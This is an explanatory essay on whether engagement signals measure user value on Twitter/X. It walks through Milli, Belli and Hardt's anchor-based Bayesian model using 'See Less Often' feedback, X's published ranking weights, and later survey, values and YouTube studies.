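# Milli, Belli and Hardt on Engagement and User Value at Twitter

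## Why engagement is an uncertain sign of value

A recommender system is software that selects which posts, videos or notifications a person sees on an online platform. Most of these systems work by predicting engagement, meaning any recorded reaction to an item, such as a click, like, reply, share or time spent looking at it. In 2021 and 2022, three researchers with access to internal data from Twitter (now X) published two studies of what a platform can and cannot learn about its users from these records.

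Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treated the value of a recommendation as not directly observable and inferred it from what millions of users did with Twitter's notifications. In their model, a retweet is stronger evidence of value than a reply, which is stronger evidence than a click. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, asked whether a platform can learn the effect of a feature by comparing users who keep it with those who switch it off. They checked such comparisons against randomized experiments in four cases. The comparisons did badly in all four and got the direction of the effect wrong in three.

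Smitha Milli was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked on both papers as a Twitter intern. Luca Belli was a Twitter employee. Moritz Hardt, a paid Twitter consultant on both papers, was at Berkeley when the first appeared and had moved to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany by the second. Twitter also funded the second study.

Their ties to Twitter gave Milli, Belli and Hardt data that academics rarely get. They had every interaction with one class of notifications over three days, records of notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and experiments in which Twitter had withheld a feature from a control group. But outsiders cannot rerun the analyses. The 2022 paper does not disclose the period over which it measured users' time on the platform, because the researchers considered the measure sensitive. The paper also favours randomized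 experiments, which Twitter was already running and which critics had attacked for lack of consent. Nothing in the paper suggests that this shaped the result, but readers have to take the underlying numbers on trust.

### How a weighted sum orders a feed

Engagement-based ranking has two steps. A model first predicts, for each candidate post, the probability that this particular user will react in each of several ways. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

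score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The post with the highest score goes to the top. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company usually choose the weights. For example, an engineer might set the weight of a like at 1, a click at 0.2 and a reply at 2, and later raise the reply weight to 5.

| Post | Like | Reply | Click | Score with reply weight 2 | Score with reply weight 5 |
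|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| A provocative opinion | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

The photo ranks first under the original weights. The opinion ranks higher once the reply weight passes 2.6, even though the posts and the reader's likely reactions are the same.

Twitter first published its ranking formula in the spring of 2023. The April version covered ten predicted reactions. Four were direct responses to the post: a like, a repost, a reply, and a reply that the post's author then engages with. Three involved looking further: opening the author's profile and liking or replying to something there, opening the conversation and doing the same, or opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes. The other three were watching half of a video, giving negative feedback such as a mute or a block, and reporting the post.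 *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the author engages with. A list that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026) has the same figures, and adds 1 for a repost and −369 for a report. In the version of 31 March 2023, which NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics quotes in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, twice its weight in the April version.

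X now uses a different model but the same method. It describes its current ranker, Phoenix, as a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that predicts engagement probabilities, and the final score as a weighted combination of them. X's first code release of 2026 left it unclear how the system weighs content, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. A much larger release in August included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. The code then adjusts the weighted sum, for instance by multiplying it by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow and by 0.625 for an author's second post in the same feed.

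These weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's reactions, not counts of what other users have done, but people often misread them as exchange rates. In August the ratio of 234 to 0.5 led many to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare reactions need large weights to have a noticeable effect. Under the 2023 weights, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply would have got 0.05 from the like and 0.027 from the reply. So a large weight on replies does not by itself show that replies dominate the feed. Social Media Today relays a conclusion from Business Insider that Phoenix focuses primarily on driving shares, and the same caution applies to it.

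A platform still has to choose the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick tracks X's code across releases and reports that the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and finally −55.72 in December. The first two steps are increases of exactly ten per cent, which suggests that someone was adjusting the weight by hand. The adjustments may well be sensible, but they don't show what the right weight would be or how X would recognize it. Milli and colleagues raised this problem in 2021, and added that even correct weights would go out of date. For example, watching a video presumably became weaker evidence of what a user wanted once Twitter began to play videos automatically.

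### What a reaction leaves open

Milli, Belli and Hardt use examples of ordinary behaviour to argue against equating engagement with value. A user may reply to a post out of anger, or click on an item because the preview gave too little information to judge it. People also watch addictive videos out of temptation. Even a like is ambiguous, since some users like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen made the general argument earlier, in *Behaviorism Is Not Enough* (2016), which urged designers of recommender systems to listen to what users say they want as well as watch what they do. Milli and colleagues cite them on the gap between engagement and value.

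Recent evidence makes it hard to count a reply as approval. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026 used a browser extension to record the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024, and compared the values that posts expressed with the values the users professed. According to Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026), posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow generally matched their values, while posts that the ranking algorithm promoted or that people replied to more often clashed with them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) takes this to mean that the algorithm learns what users hate and shows them more of it. That goes a little far, because the study compared posts with users' convictions, and someone can disagree with a post and still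 find it worthwhile.

The temptation problem is worst for passive signals such as viewing time. When Twitter published its 2023 formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the fact that it apparently did not predict whether a user would pause on a tweet, arguing that optimizing for pauses amplifies trashy content that people cannot help staring at. X's August 2026 code, by contrast, adds 0.004 to a post's score for each predicted second of viewing. In October, Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing a long article is probably better evidence of value than stopping at a lurid picture, but a raw count of seconds does not distinguish the two. Spider's Web also reports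 an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which the average time Americans spend on X has risen by almost 40% since around July. The analyst could not explain the rise and did not rule out a fault in the data. Even if the rise is real, it does not show whether those users are happier with what they see.

Readers can also get value from a post without engaging with it. In a dispute that Mowshowitz recounts, the statistician Nate Silver complained that a New York Times post about Iran had drawn 94 likes in 45 minutes, though the account had 53 million followers. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, answered that the article was behind a paywall, and that a post will rank lower if only 0.1% of users can get value from it. The economist Alan Cole objected that a link is useful because it backs up a claim, which the headline alone can often do. On Cole's view, a reader can benefit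 from a link without clicking it, and a system that learns from clicks has no record of that benefit.

Still, platforms have good reasons to rely on engagement. It is plentiful and requires no extra effort from users. X's system gathers a few thousand candidate posts for a fresh request and shows about 35 of them, and it could not ask users what they think of each candidate. Explicit feedback is much scarcer, because most people who dislike a post scroll past it without pressing anything. Milli and colleagues accept that a user who likes an item is more likely to value it than one who only clicks. Their own method uses clicks, replies and retweets as inputs, but they object to treating those reactions as the goal.

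X's engineers also treat some reactions as unwelcome. Their formula subtracts points for predicted mutes, blocks and reports. Mick found that in November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says predicted replies to a post with the reply label do not count towards its rank, although Mick could not confirm that this setting was on. Mowshowitz, who calls predicted engagement "a terrible proxy target", would go further and have X's chatbot Grok read each reply to judge whether its writer is glad the original post exists. Both approaches adjust the weighted sum without defining what it is supposed to approximate.

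### Value as a choice the designer makes

Milli and colleagues drew on measurement theory, the set of methods that social scientists use for things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. The theory separates a construct, which is what a researcher wants to know about, from its operationalization, which is how the researcher measures it. For example, a researcher who measures the construct of socio-economic status by income alone will give a pensioner with a paid-off house and large savings the same status as a young worker who has the same income and owns nothing. More accurate income figures would not help, because the measure leaves out wealth. The computer scientists Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach had already applied the theory to computing, arguing that many harms from computational systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure.

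Recommender systems usually measure value as a weighted sum of users' reactions. The validity of this measure is the degree to which it captures value. More engagement after a change to the system cannot establish validity, because the doubt is whether engagement reflects value at all, so the 2021 paper reports no engagement results. It instead uses the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook for test designers that lists five kinds of evidence for validity.

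The designer of a measure of value can first check whether it draws on enough information. If a platform records only clicks, no formula will extract a worthwhile notion of value from them, and the platform needs to give users more ways to respond. Interviews and user research can test whether people act for the reasons the designer assumes, and can reveal, for example, that some people use likes as bookmarks. The designer can also check whether the signals relate to one another as expected, and whether the measure predicts something outside it, such as users' survey answers about which posts they value. Finally, the designer can look at the consequences of using the measure. If a platform optimizes for it and more users complain or leave, the designer has reason to revise it.

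None of these checks determines which notion of value the designer should adopt. The designer of a news service might care whether an item informed the reader, while the designer of a site for friends might care whether it pleased them. In the Twitter model, the meaning of "value" depends on two choices. The designer chooses one behaviour as an anchor, by assuming how it relates to value, and draws a diagram of how the other behaviours depend on value and on each other. With "See Less Often" as the anchor, "value" means roughly that the user would not ask for fewer notifications like this. A designer who chose a different button could get a different quantity from the same data.

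Value in this sense is binary and applies to a single item, so it differs from welfare. A person might value each of sixty posts but regret the hour spent on them, or find an irritating post useful a week later, and a model of single items would capture neither. The 2022 study measures minutes spent on the platform and, in one case, how often users block strangers who mention them, so it does not measure welfare either.

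Effects on politics fall outside both papers too, but Belli and Hardt studied them with Ferenc Huszár and others in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. Using a randomized control group of nearly two million daily active accounts with a reverse-chronological feed, they found that Twitter's ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Amplification concerns who gets an audience and does not show that anyone changed their mind. A *Nature* study of nearly 5,000 X users, described in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), did examine opinions. It found that turning on the ranked feed may have made users' views more conservative, and that the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed.

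## Inferring value from what Twitter users did

The 2021 model calculates the probability that a user valued a notification, given everything the user did with it. This probability is P(V=1 | A, B), where V is 1 if the user valued the notification and 0 if not, A is the anchor, and B is the list of all the other behaviours, with a 1 for each that happened and a 0 for each that did not. Milli and colleagues propose replacing the weighted sum of reactions with this probability.

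Twitter's logs do not record which notifications a user valued, so the probability cannot be calculated from them directly. Milli and colleagues therefore used the "See Less Often" button (SLO) as an anchor. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value, so P(V=1 | SLO=1) = 0. A designer could instead use a positive signal, such as an upvote, as the anchor and set the probability close to 1.

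### Three assumptions about the anchor

The designer's diagram is a Bayesian network, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. The variables with arrows into the anchor are its parents. Value is one of them, and there may be others. The method needs three assumptions:

- **The anchor carries information about value, whatever else the user did.** For every pattern of behaviour b, P(A=1 | B=b, V=1) ≠ P(A=1 | B=b, V=0).
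- **The anchor causes no other behaviour.** No arrows leave it. Milli and colleagues argue that strong feedback is usually the last thing a user does with an item. A report button, for instance, removes the post from view.
- **Once the user has pressed the button, its other parents add nothing about value.** In symbols, P(V=1 | A=1, other parents) = P(V=1 | A=1). The argument is that people give such feedback only when they are sure of their opinion, so it makes no difference whether they clicked on the notification first.

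The last assumption applies only to users who press SLO. Among users who don't, a click can still be evidence of value. The assumption also follows from the choice Milli and colleagues made, because if nobody ever presses SLO on a notification they value, that is true whether or not they clicked on it.

### Why two equations are enough

Take a single pattern of behaviour b, such as "clicked, replied and did nothing else". Twitter can count how often the pattern occurred with SLO and how often without it. The aim is to split the same notifications differently, into those the user valued and those the user did not. Call the two unknown shares u₁ = P(B=b, V=1) and u₀ = P(B=b, V=0). Let a₁ be the probability that a user with this pattern presses the button on a valued notification, and a₀ the probability for an unvalued one. Then:

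P(B=b, A=1) = a₁u₁ + a₀u₀

P(B=b, A=0) = (1 − a₁)u₁ + (1 − a₀)u₀

The left-hand sides are in the logs. If a₁ and a₀ are known and differ, the equations have exactly one solution. If a₁ and a₀ are equal, the equations determine only the total u₁ + u₀, not the two shares. The 2×2 coefficient matrix has a determinant of size |a₁ − a₀|, so it can be inverted whenever the anchor carries information about value. Dividing u₁ by u₁ + u₀ then gives P(V=1 | B=b), and Bayes' rule accounts for whether the user also pressed the button.

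The logs do not contain a₁ and a₀, since both depend on the hidden V, but the designer can work them out using the other assumptions. Because no behaviour depends on the anchor, the anchor's rates depend only on its parents and not on the whole pattern b. The designer then has to supply the overall probability of value, the probability of value given the anchor, and an estimate of how common each combination of the anchor's other parents is among valued and unvalued items. With SLO as the anchor, a₁ is zero.

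Epidemiologists use the same inversion to correct for measurement error. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, adapts it from an epidemiology textbook and cautions that the correction increases random error and that, if the assumed error rates are wrong, the answer stays biased however much data there is. Data from Twitter's millions of users can therefore reduce only the random error.

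### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest when the anchor depends on value and nothing else. The equations then reduce to:

P(V=1 | B) = 1 − P(V=0) × P(SLO | B) / P(SLO)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that users do not value half of their notifications and press SLO on 2% of all notifications. Since they press it only on notifications they do not value, they must press it on 4% of those. Now suppose that they press it on 1% of the notifications they reply to. Since 1% is a quarter of 4%, they do not value a quarter of the notifications they reply to, and the probability of value given a reply is 0.75.

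Suppose also that users press SLO on 6% of the notifications they click. By the same reasoning, 150% of the clicked notifications would be unvalued, and the probability of value would be −0.5. A probability can't be negative, so at least one assumption is false, probably the assumption that SLO depends on value alone. People often have to click a notification to find out whether they want fewer like it, so clicking raises the SLO rate directly. Pearl likewise treats results outside the range from 0 to 1 as a sign that the data and the assumed error mechanism are incompatible. A result inside the range is only weak evidence that the assumptions are true, since a false assumption can also produce a believable number.

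The starting probability of 0.5 is a convention. If users valued only 20% of notifications, the reply in the example would get 0.6 instead of 0.75. Milli and colleagues consider the choice unimportant because it only rescales the results. That is reasonable for ranking, but it means that 0.75 does not show that users valued three quarters of the tweets they replied to.

### The notification data

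Milli and colleagues applied the model to push notifications that Twitter's algorithms had selected, such as a message that several people had just liked someone's tweet. Users usually got fewer than one a day. Each notification appeared on the phone's home screen and in the notifications tab inside the app. The researchers treated opening it from the home screen ("Open") and clicking it in the tab ("Click") as separate behaviours.

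After opening or clicking, a user could like, retweet, quote or reply to the tweet, follow a link or watch a video. The logs also recorded whether the user lingered on the tweet for more than 6, 12 or 20 seconds, and whether the user was then active in the app for more than a threshold number of minutes. A user could also opt out of home-screen notifications. The researchers attributed an opt-out to any algorithmic notification the user had seen in the previous day.

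In the full network, value has an arrow to every behaviour except viewing the notifications tab, because people view the tab for many other reasons. Click and Open have arrows to the behaviours they make possible, such as replies. SLO's four parents are value, viewing the tab, Click and Open.

X still collects most of these signals. Its undated help page, *Notifications Recommendations*, lists opens, tab clicks, replies, lingering and disabling notifications among the feedback X gathers, and says that choosing "See Less Often" affects what a user receives. But the main ranking models the page describes predict whether the user will click and engage, with a penalty for likely negative feedback, rather than estimating a hidden value.

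### What the extra arrows changed

Milli and colleagues compared the full network with two simpler ones. Naive Bayes assumes that each behaviour depends only on value, as in the worked example. The intermediate network includes every technical prerequisite, such as having to click or open before replying, but has no arrows from Click and Open to SLO. For each behaviour, the table gives the probability of value for a notification given that behaviour, whatever else the user did. The researchers replaced negative results with zero.

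| Behaviour | Naive Bayes | No arrows from Click and Open to SLO | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Linger over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Like | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| High active minutes | 0 | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Open | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Click | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opt out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

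Naive Bayes fails badly, giving a click a "probability" of −1.194 and an opt-out one of −99.74 before negative values are set to zero. By the formula from the worked example, these values imply that users pressed SLO about 4.4 times as often on notifications they had clicked as on notifications in general, and about 200 times as often on those linked to an opt-out. Both Click and SLO require a visit to the notifications tab, so a notification that the user never saw there could get neither. The higher SLO rate on clicked notifications therefore need not mean that people disliked what they clicked.

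The intermediate network deals with that problem and gives valid probabilities for everything except opting out. But the results are still strange, because eight of the twelve other behaviours fall below the starting value of 0.5, so a click, a watched video or a long look at the tweet would count as evidence against value. Milli and colleagues found that users were more likely to press SLO after clicking or opening a notification, probably because they needed to see the tweet first. Adding the two missing arrows to the network moved all twelve behaviours above 0.5.

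The arrows work by changing the comparison. Write w for the combination of tab view, Click and Open. When nobody presses SLO on a valued item, the equations give, for a pattern b that includes w:

P(V=1 | b) = 1 − P(V=0 | w) × P(SLO | b) / P(SLO | w)

The new formula compares the SLO rate for notifications that users replied to with the rate for all clicked notifications, instead of the rate for all notifications. For example, suppose users press SLO on 2% of all notifications, 6% of those they click, and 2% of those they click and reply to. The simple formula gives a probability of 0.5 that a user who replied valued the notification, which is no evidence either way. But the SLO rate is much lower for notifications with replies than for clicked notifications overall. If 35% of clicked notifications were unvalued, the new formula gives a probability of about 0.88.

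The full network also distinguishes combinations of behaviour. High active minutes after opening a notification from the home screen give a probability of 0.906, against 0.641 after a click in the notifications tab. A click alone gives 0.652, so a long stay after a click adds nothing. Milli and colleagues find this sensible, because someone who clicks in the tab was already using the app, so the notification may have had little to do with how long they stayed. A weighted sum with a single weight for active minutes would add the same amount in both cases. The model can also be refitted as habits change, provided the anchor and the arrows still hold, which partly solves the problem of outdated weights.

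The full network still gives one impossible value, −0.072 for opting out, before the correction to zero, so its assumptions do not quite fit the data. *Clinical Tagging with Joint Probabilistic Models* (Halpern, Horng and Sontag, 2016), whose use of anchors Milli and colleagues call the closest to their own, infers patients' conditions from hospital records. It looks for the valid probabilities that best fit the data, instead of inverting the matrix and cutting off values outside the valid range. The choice of method hardly matters for an error as small as −0.072, and neither method would fix a model that produces −99.74.

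### Where the numbers depend on assumptions

Milli and colleagues revised the network because its results looked wrong, then cited the revised network's plausible results as evidence for it. The revision was well founded, since the link between clicking and SLO was visible in the data. But once they had used their expectations to repair the model, agreement with those expectations was no longer much of a test. Some of the agreement did not depend on the network, since all three models, including naive Bayes, rank retweets above likes, likes above replies and replies above clicks. The full network changed the level of the numbers and the ranking of passive signals. The figure for lingering more than 20 seconds rose from 0.296 to 0.991, above that for a retweet.

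That last figure is somewhat doubtful, because the model treats the absence of SLO as a good sign, and people who stare at a lurid picture may be no more likely to press SLO than people who are reading with interest. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), who present a later model of hidden value for YouTube's short videos in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, warn that a long watch can be passive consumption. Similarly, if people who reply in anger would rather keep arguing than see fewer such tweets, the model counts their replies as signs of value.

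The values for Click and Open have a different weakness: they do not come from SLO at all. As parents of SLO they belong to w, and the model needs P(V=0 | w) before it can use the SLO rates. Milli and colleagues estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with notifications that its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. With those settings, the probability of value after a click is:

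1 − 0.5 × (click rate for random notifications / click rate for chosen notifications)

We can calculate from the reported 0.652 that users clicked random notifications about 70% as often as chosen ones. The rest of what determines the figure is assumed. If users had valued a fifth of the random notifications, which doesn't seem absurd, the same click rates would give 0.75.

The comparison also attributes the whole difference in clicks to value. Milli and colleagues concede that this may be wrong, because if Twitter had trained its algorithm to get clicks, users would click its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value. They call the method a heuristic suitable for rough estimates. This weakness is awkward because the method is meant to escape click optimization, yet past click optimization can make clicks look valuable. The error is smaller for stronger signals. If every reply followed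 a click, and users valued only 40% of what they clicked rather than 65%, the figure for replies would fall from 0.93 to about 0.88.

SLO was also available only in the notifications tab. A user who opened a notification from the home screen and never saw it in the tab could not press the button, so a₁ and a₀ were both zero and the two equations could not separate valued from unvalued notifications. Strictly, this breaks the assumption that the anchor is informative whatever else the user did. The paper does not explain how the fitting dealt with these cases. Any evidence from SLO about home-screen openings must come from people who also saw the notification in the tab, and they may not be typical. This problem could affect the 0.906 for active minutes after an opening, which is one of the paper's more persuasive results.

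People may also press such buttons on things they value. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports interviews with 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu, 21 of whom had marked posts as "Not interested". Several thought the button important for reducing repetition and getting a more varied feed. Someone who uses it that way might like the post but have seen enough similar ones. The study is small and concerns other platforms, but "See Less Often" is, if anything, a more natural label for that request than "Not interested". In the worked example, if a fifth of SLO presses were on notifications that users valued, the reply's probability would be 0.92 instead of 0.75.

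Others press these buttons strategically. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that Milli co-wrote after a workshop with platform staff, cites evidence that some Twitter users reported or dismissed tweets to help themselves or a cause. The review also finds that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use such controls, apart from following accounts. The method relies on relative rates, so it can still work when few people press the button, but its results may be biased if those people differ from the rest. For example, if people who reply often never use the controls, replies will look more valuable than they are. Still, the review reports that negative controls often correlate well with measures of quality and with users' answers about individual items, which supports using SLO as a rough sign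 of low value.

Halpern and colleagues checked whether their hidden variables represented the intended conditions. They held back billing codes as a stand-in for the true diagnosis and tested whether the model could identify a condition missing from a patient's list. It was right 68% of the time, against 61% for a model that treated the anchors as the true diagnoses. Without an extra term tying the hidden variables to the anchors, the model's predictions of diagnoses got worse even as it fitted the rest of the records better, because the variables drifted to represent something other than the intended conditions. Milli and colleagues solved for value directly instead of searching for the best fit, so their model could not drift in this way. But they had no equivalent of the billing codes, so they could not check whether a user would have said they valued a notification with a score of 0.95.

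## Checking inferred value against surveys and live tests

The obvious way to check an inferred value of 0.95 is to ask the user. Survey answers fall under one of the five kinds of validity evidence that Milli and colleagues took from the *Standards* in 2021. They gave a Twitter example of each kind but tested only one.

| Kind of evidence | Example for Twitter | Tested in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Are the recorded behaviours rich enough to capture value? Clicks alone would not be. | No |
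| Cognitive processes | Do people like a tweet because they value it, or to bookmark it or end a conversation? | No |
| Internal structure | Is a like stronger evidence of value than a click? | Yes |
| Relations with other variables | Does inferred value predict survey answers about valued content? Is it independent of the author's sex and race? | No |
| Consequences | Do more users complain or leave once the platform ranks by inferred value? | No |

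A measure can have the internal structure its designer expects and still measure the wrong thing. Students may do worse on the later, harder questions of a mathematics exam even if the exam mostly tests reading speed. Similarly, the anchor model could correctly place likes above clicks while tracking how little a notification annoyed people, which is not quite what most designers mean by value. Detecting this error would require evidence from outside the model, and the 2021 paper contains neither a survey comparison nor a live ranking test.

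Milli and colleagues had good reason not to judge the model by engagement. If Twitter had ranked notifications by inferred value and clicks had fallen by 3%, users could have been getting fewer notifications they wanted or fewer teasers they regretted opening. But a live test could have counted complaints and users who left, instead of clicks.

### What surveys can offer

The 2024 workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues drew on a day of discussion among 18 participants. Five of the seven platforms represented were already surveying users about individual posts. Platforms usually survey a random sample of users, so the answers don't come only from the few people who press feedback buttons. But answers are scarce, and a ranking system has to predict them for everyone else. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted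 for only about 4% of the variation.

Survey answers also depend on the question. Participants said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" was a low bar. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. A survey therefore involves the same sort of choice as an anchor, because the designer decides what to ask.

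The workshop paper's most relevant evidence for "See Less Often" comes from Facebook. In 2022 the company used light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, to train a model that predicted dislikes. Using the model in ranking raised a "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%. This suggests that a button like "See Less Often" carries information about what people say they value. The result doesn't test whether the button can also be used to work out what a reply or a long look means.

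Several platforms said at least one of their survey-based models correlated with long-term retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 806 American Twitter users conducted in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based Twitter feed and hid them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one (yes, no or indifferent). They also described the author's emotions and their own, and judged which way any political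 tweets leaned and whether they were hostile to the other side.

Overall, participants rated the engagement-based tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). But they rated political tweets in the engagement-based feed 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed. The raw answers are easier to interpret, and Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) reported them in the supplement to a preprint of the same title. Participants did not want about 13% of the tweets in each feed. Among political tweets, they did not want 16% in the chronological feed and 22% in the engagement-based feed, though they still wanted 56% of the political tweets in the latter.

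The effects on tone were larger. Expressed anger was 0.47 SD higher in the engagement-based feed, and hostility towards a political out-group was 0.24 SD higher. About 8.5% of tweets in the chronological feed expressed such hostility, and the share was roughly three percentage points higher in the engagement-based feed. The researchers expected the algorithm's choices to make readers happier and less angry, but readers felt more of every emotion in the survey, including anger and happiness. Separate labels from GPT-4, a language model, also showed more anger and hostility in the engagement-based feed.

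Twitter's own experiments show that the engagement-based feed raises time spent on the platform, so the audit supports the premise that, at least for politics, what people do can differ from what they say they want. The audit covered a single period, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general. The engagement-based feed also included tweets from accounts that participants did not follow, so the comparison mixes the effect of ranking with the effect of a wider choice of tweets.

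The audit did not test the anchor model, because the researchers asked for ratings but did not calculate an inferred value for any tweet. In the preprint, Milli and colleagues describe the 2021 method as using passive engagement only to the extent that it is consistent with users' stated preferences and predicts them. Twitter could have tested whether the method did this by asking a random sample of users about notifications they had received and checking whether notifications with higher inferred values got more "yes" answers.

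### A feed ranked by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people say they want. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept each participant's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed. Readers' happiness was 0.44 SD higher than with the chronological feed, compared with 0.12 SD higher for the engagement-based feed.

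The feed ranked by stated preference became less partisan mainly by dropping tweets from the reader's political out-group. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Ranking this way could therefore show people more of what they already believe. Earlier work on Facebook by Agan and others found that ranking by stated preference had the opposite effect for groups defined by race or religion, reducing exposure to the reader's own group. People may avoid political opponents more deliberately than they avoid other outsiders.

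The simulation could draw on only two sets of ten tweets per person, one of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. The small pool also limited how much re-ranking could do. The two sets shared 2.35 tweets on average, leaving about 18 different ones, and participants said they wanted nearly two thirds of these, or about eleven. Since there were only ten places to fill, the procedure mostly removed unwanted tweets and chose among the rest at random.

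This may explain why changing the tie-breaking rule had such a large effect. When the researchers used hostility towards an out-group to break ties, hostile content fell sharply, and the feed no longer increased readers' exposure to their own side. A platform could perhaps get much of the benefit of stated preferences this way without the drawback, but it would be adding its own social goal to what users asked for.

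### Which reactions match people's values

The audit does not show which reactions lead the ranking away from what people want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined likes, reposts and replies separately in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a study of 715 American X users. 404 Media interpreted the study as evidence of an algorithm learning what people hate.

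Epstein and colleagues compared participants' own values with the values expressed in posts, using a list of 19 basic human values such as caring, tradition and security. A language model labelled the posts for these values. The researchers then estimated which values made the algorithm more likely to promote a post from an account the user followed, and which made users more likely to react to a post. The table gives average rank correlations with participants' own values. A correlation of 1 means that two lists of values are in the same order, and −1 means that they are in reverse order.

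| Compared with participants' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values associated with reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values associated with liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values associated with replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The overall correlation for amplified values was −0.15. This part of the analysis covers only posts from followed accounts, so a wider choice of posts cannot explain the negative correlation, as it might in the audit. In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats, at −0.20, but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04.

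These results support the audit's finding on political tweets but fit less well with its finding that people slightly preferred the engagement-based feed overall. But the two studies measured different things, and a post that clashes with someone's values may still interest them. The negative correlation may also be largely due to a few values. The algorithm demoted posts that expressed caring and promoted posts about following rules, security and tradition. Many people rank caring among their top values, so this pattern alone would produce a negative correlation for them, whatever they thought of the posts.

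The results for separate reactions complicate the case against engagement. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, so a platform might improve its ranking a good deal by changing how it treats replies. The three reactions also rank in the same order as in the anchor model, with reposts first, then likes, then replies. This gives the model modest outside support, since the results come from a different part of the platform and use a different notion of value. But the model's probabilities of value after a reply and after a like are almost the same, at 0.932 and 0.949. Epstein and colleagues' correlations are not on the same scale, but they suggest a much wider gap.

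The evidence on replies is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of the 961 reactions from 149 participants, or about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm learns from those replies and shows them more such posts, but they say this needs a causal test. They also rely on the large reply weight in Twitter's 2023 code, which may not have given replies much influence on a feed from autumn 2024.

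### A live test at YouTube

Google engineers have since put a model of hidden value into a working recommender system, for YouTube's short videos. Chang and colleagues wanted to separate a user's interest in a video from things that affect viewing regardless of interest. Almost anyone may finish a ten-second clip, for instance, and some people press "like" far more readily than others. Their model predicts each kind of feedback as a sum of two parts:

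log-odds of the reaction = baseline + value advantage

The baseline depends only on the video's length, the user's habits and the viewing session. The engineers train it separately, and the main training step cannot change it. This encourages the hidden value to account only for what the baseline doesn't explain. In an invented example, the model gives a user an 80% chance of finishing each of two videos. The first lasts ten seconds and has a baseline of 80%, so its value advantage is zero. The second lasts 90 seconds and has a baseline of 20%, so its advantage is about 2.8, a strong sign of interest. In the trained model, predicted watch time rose with video length while the part of the score that reflects viewing stayed roughly flat, which suggests that the separation worked.

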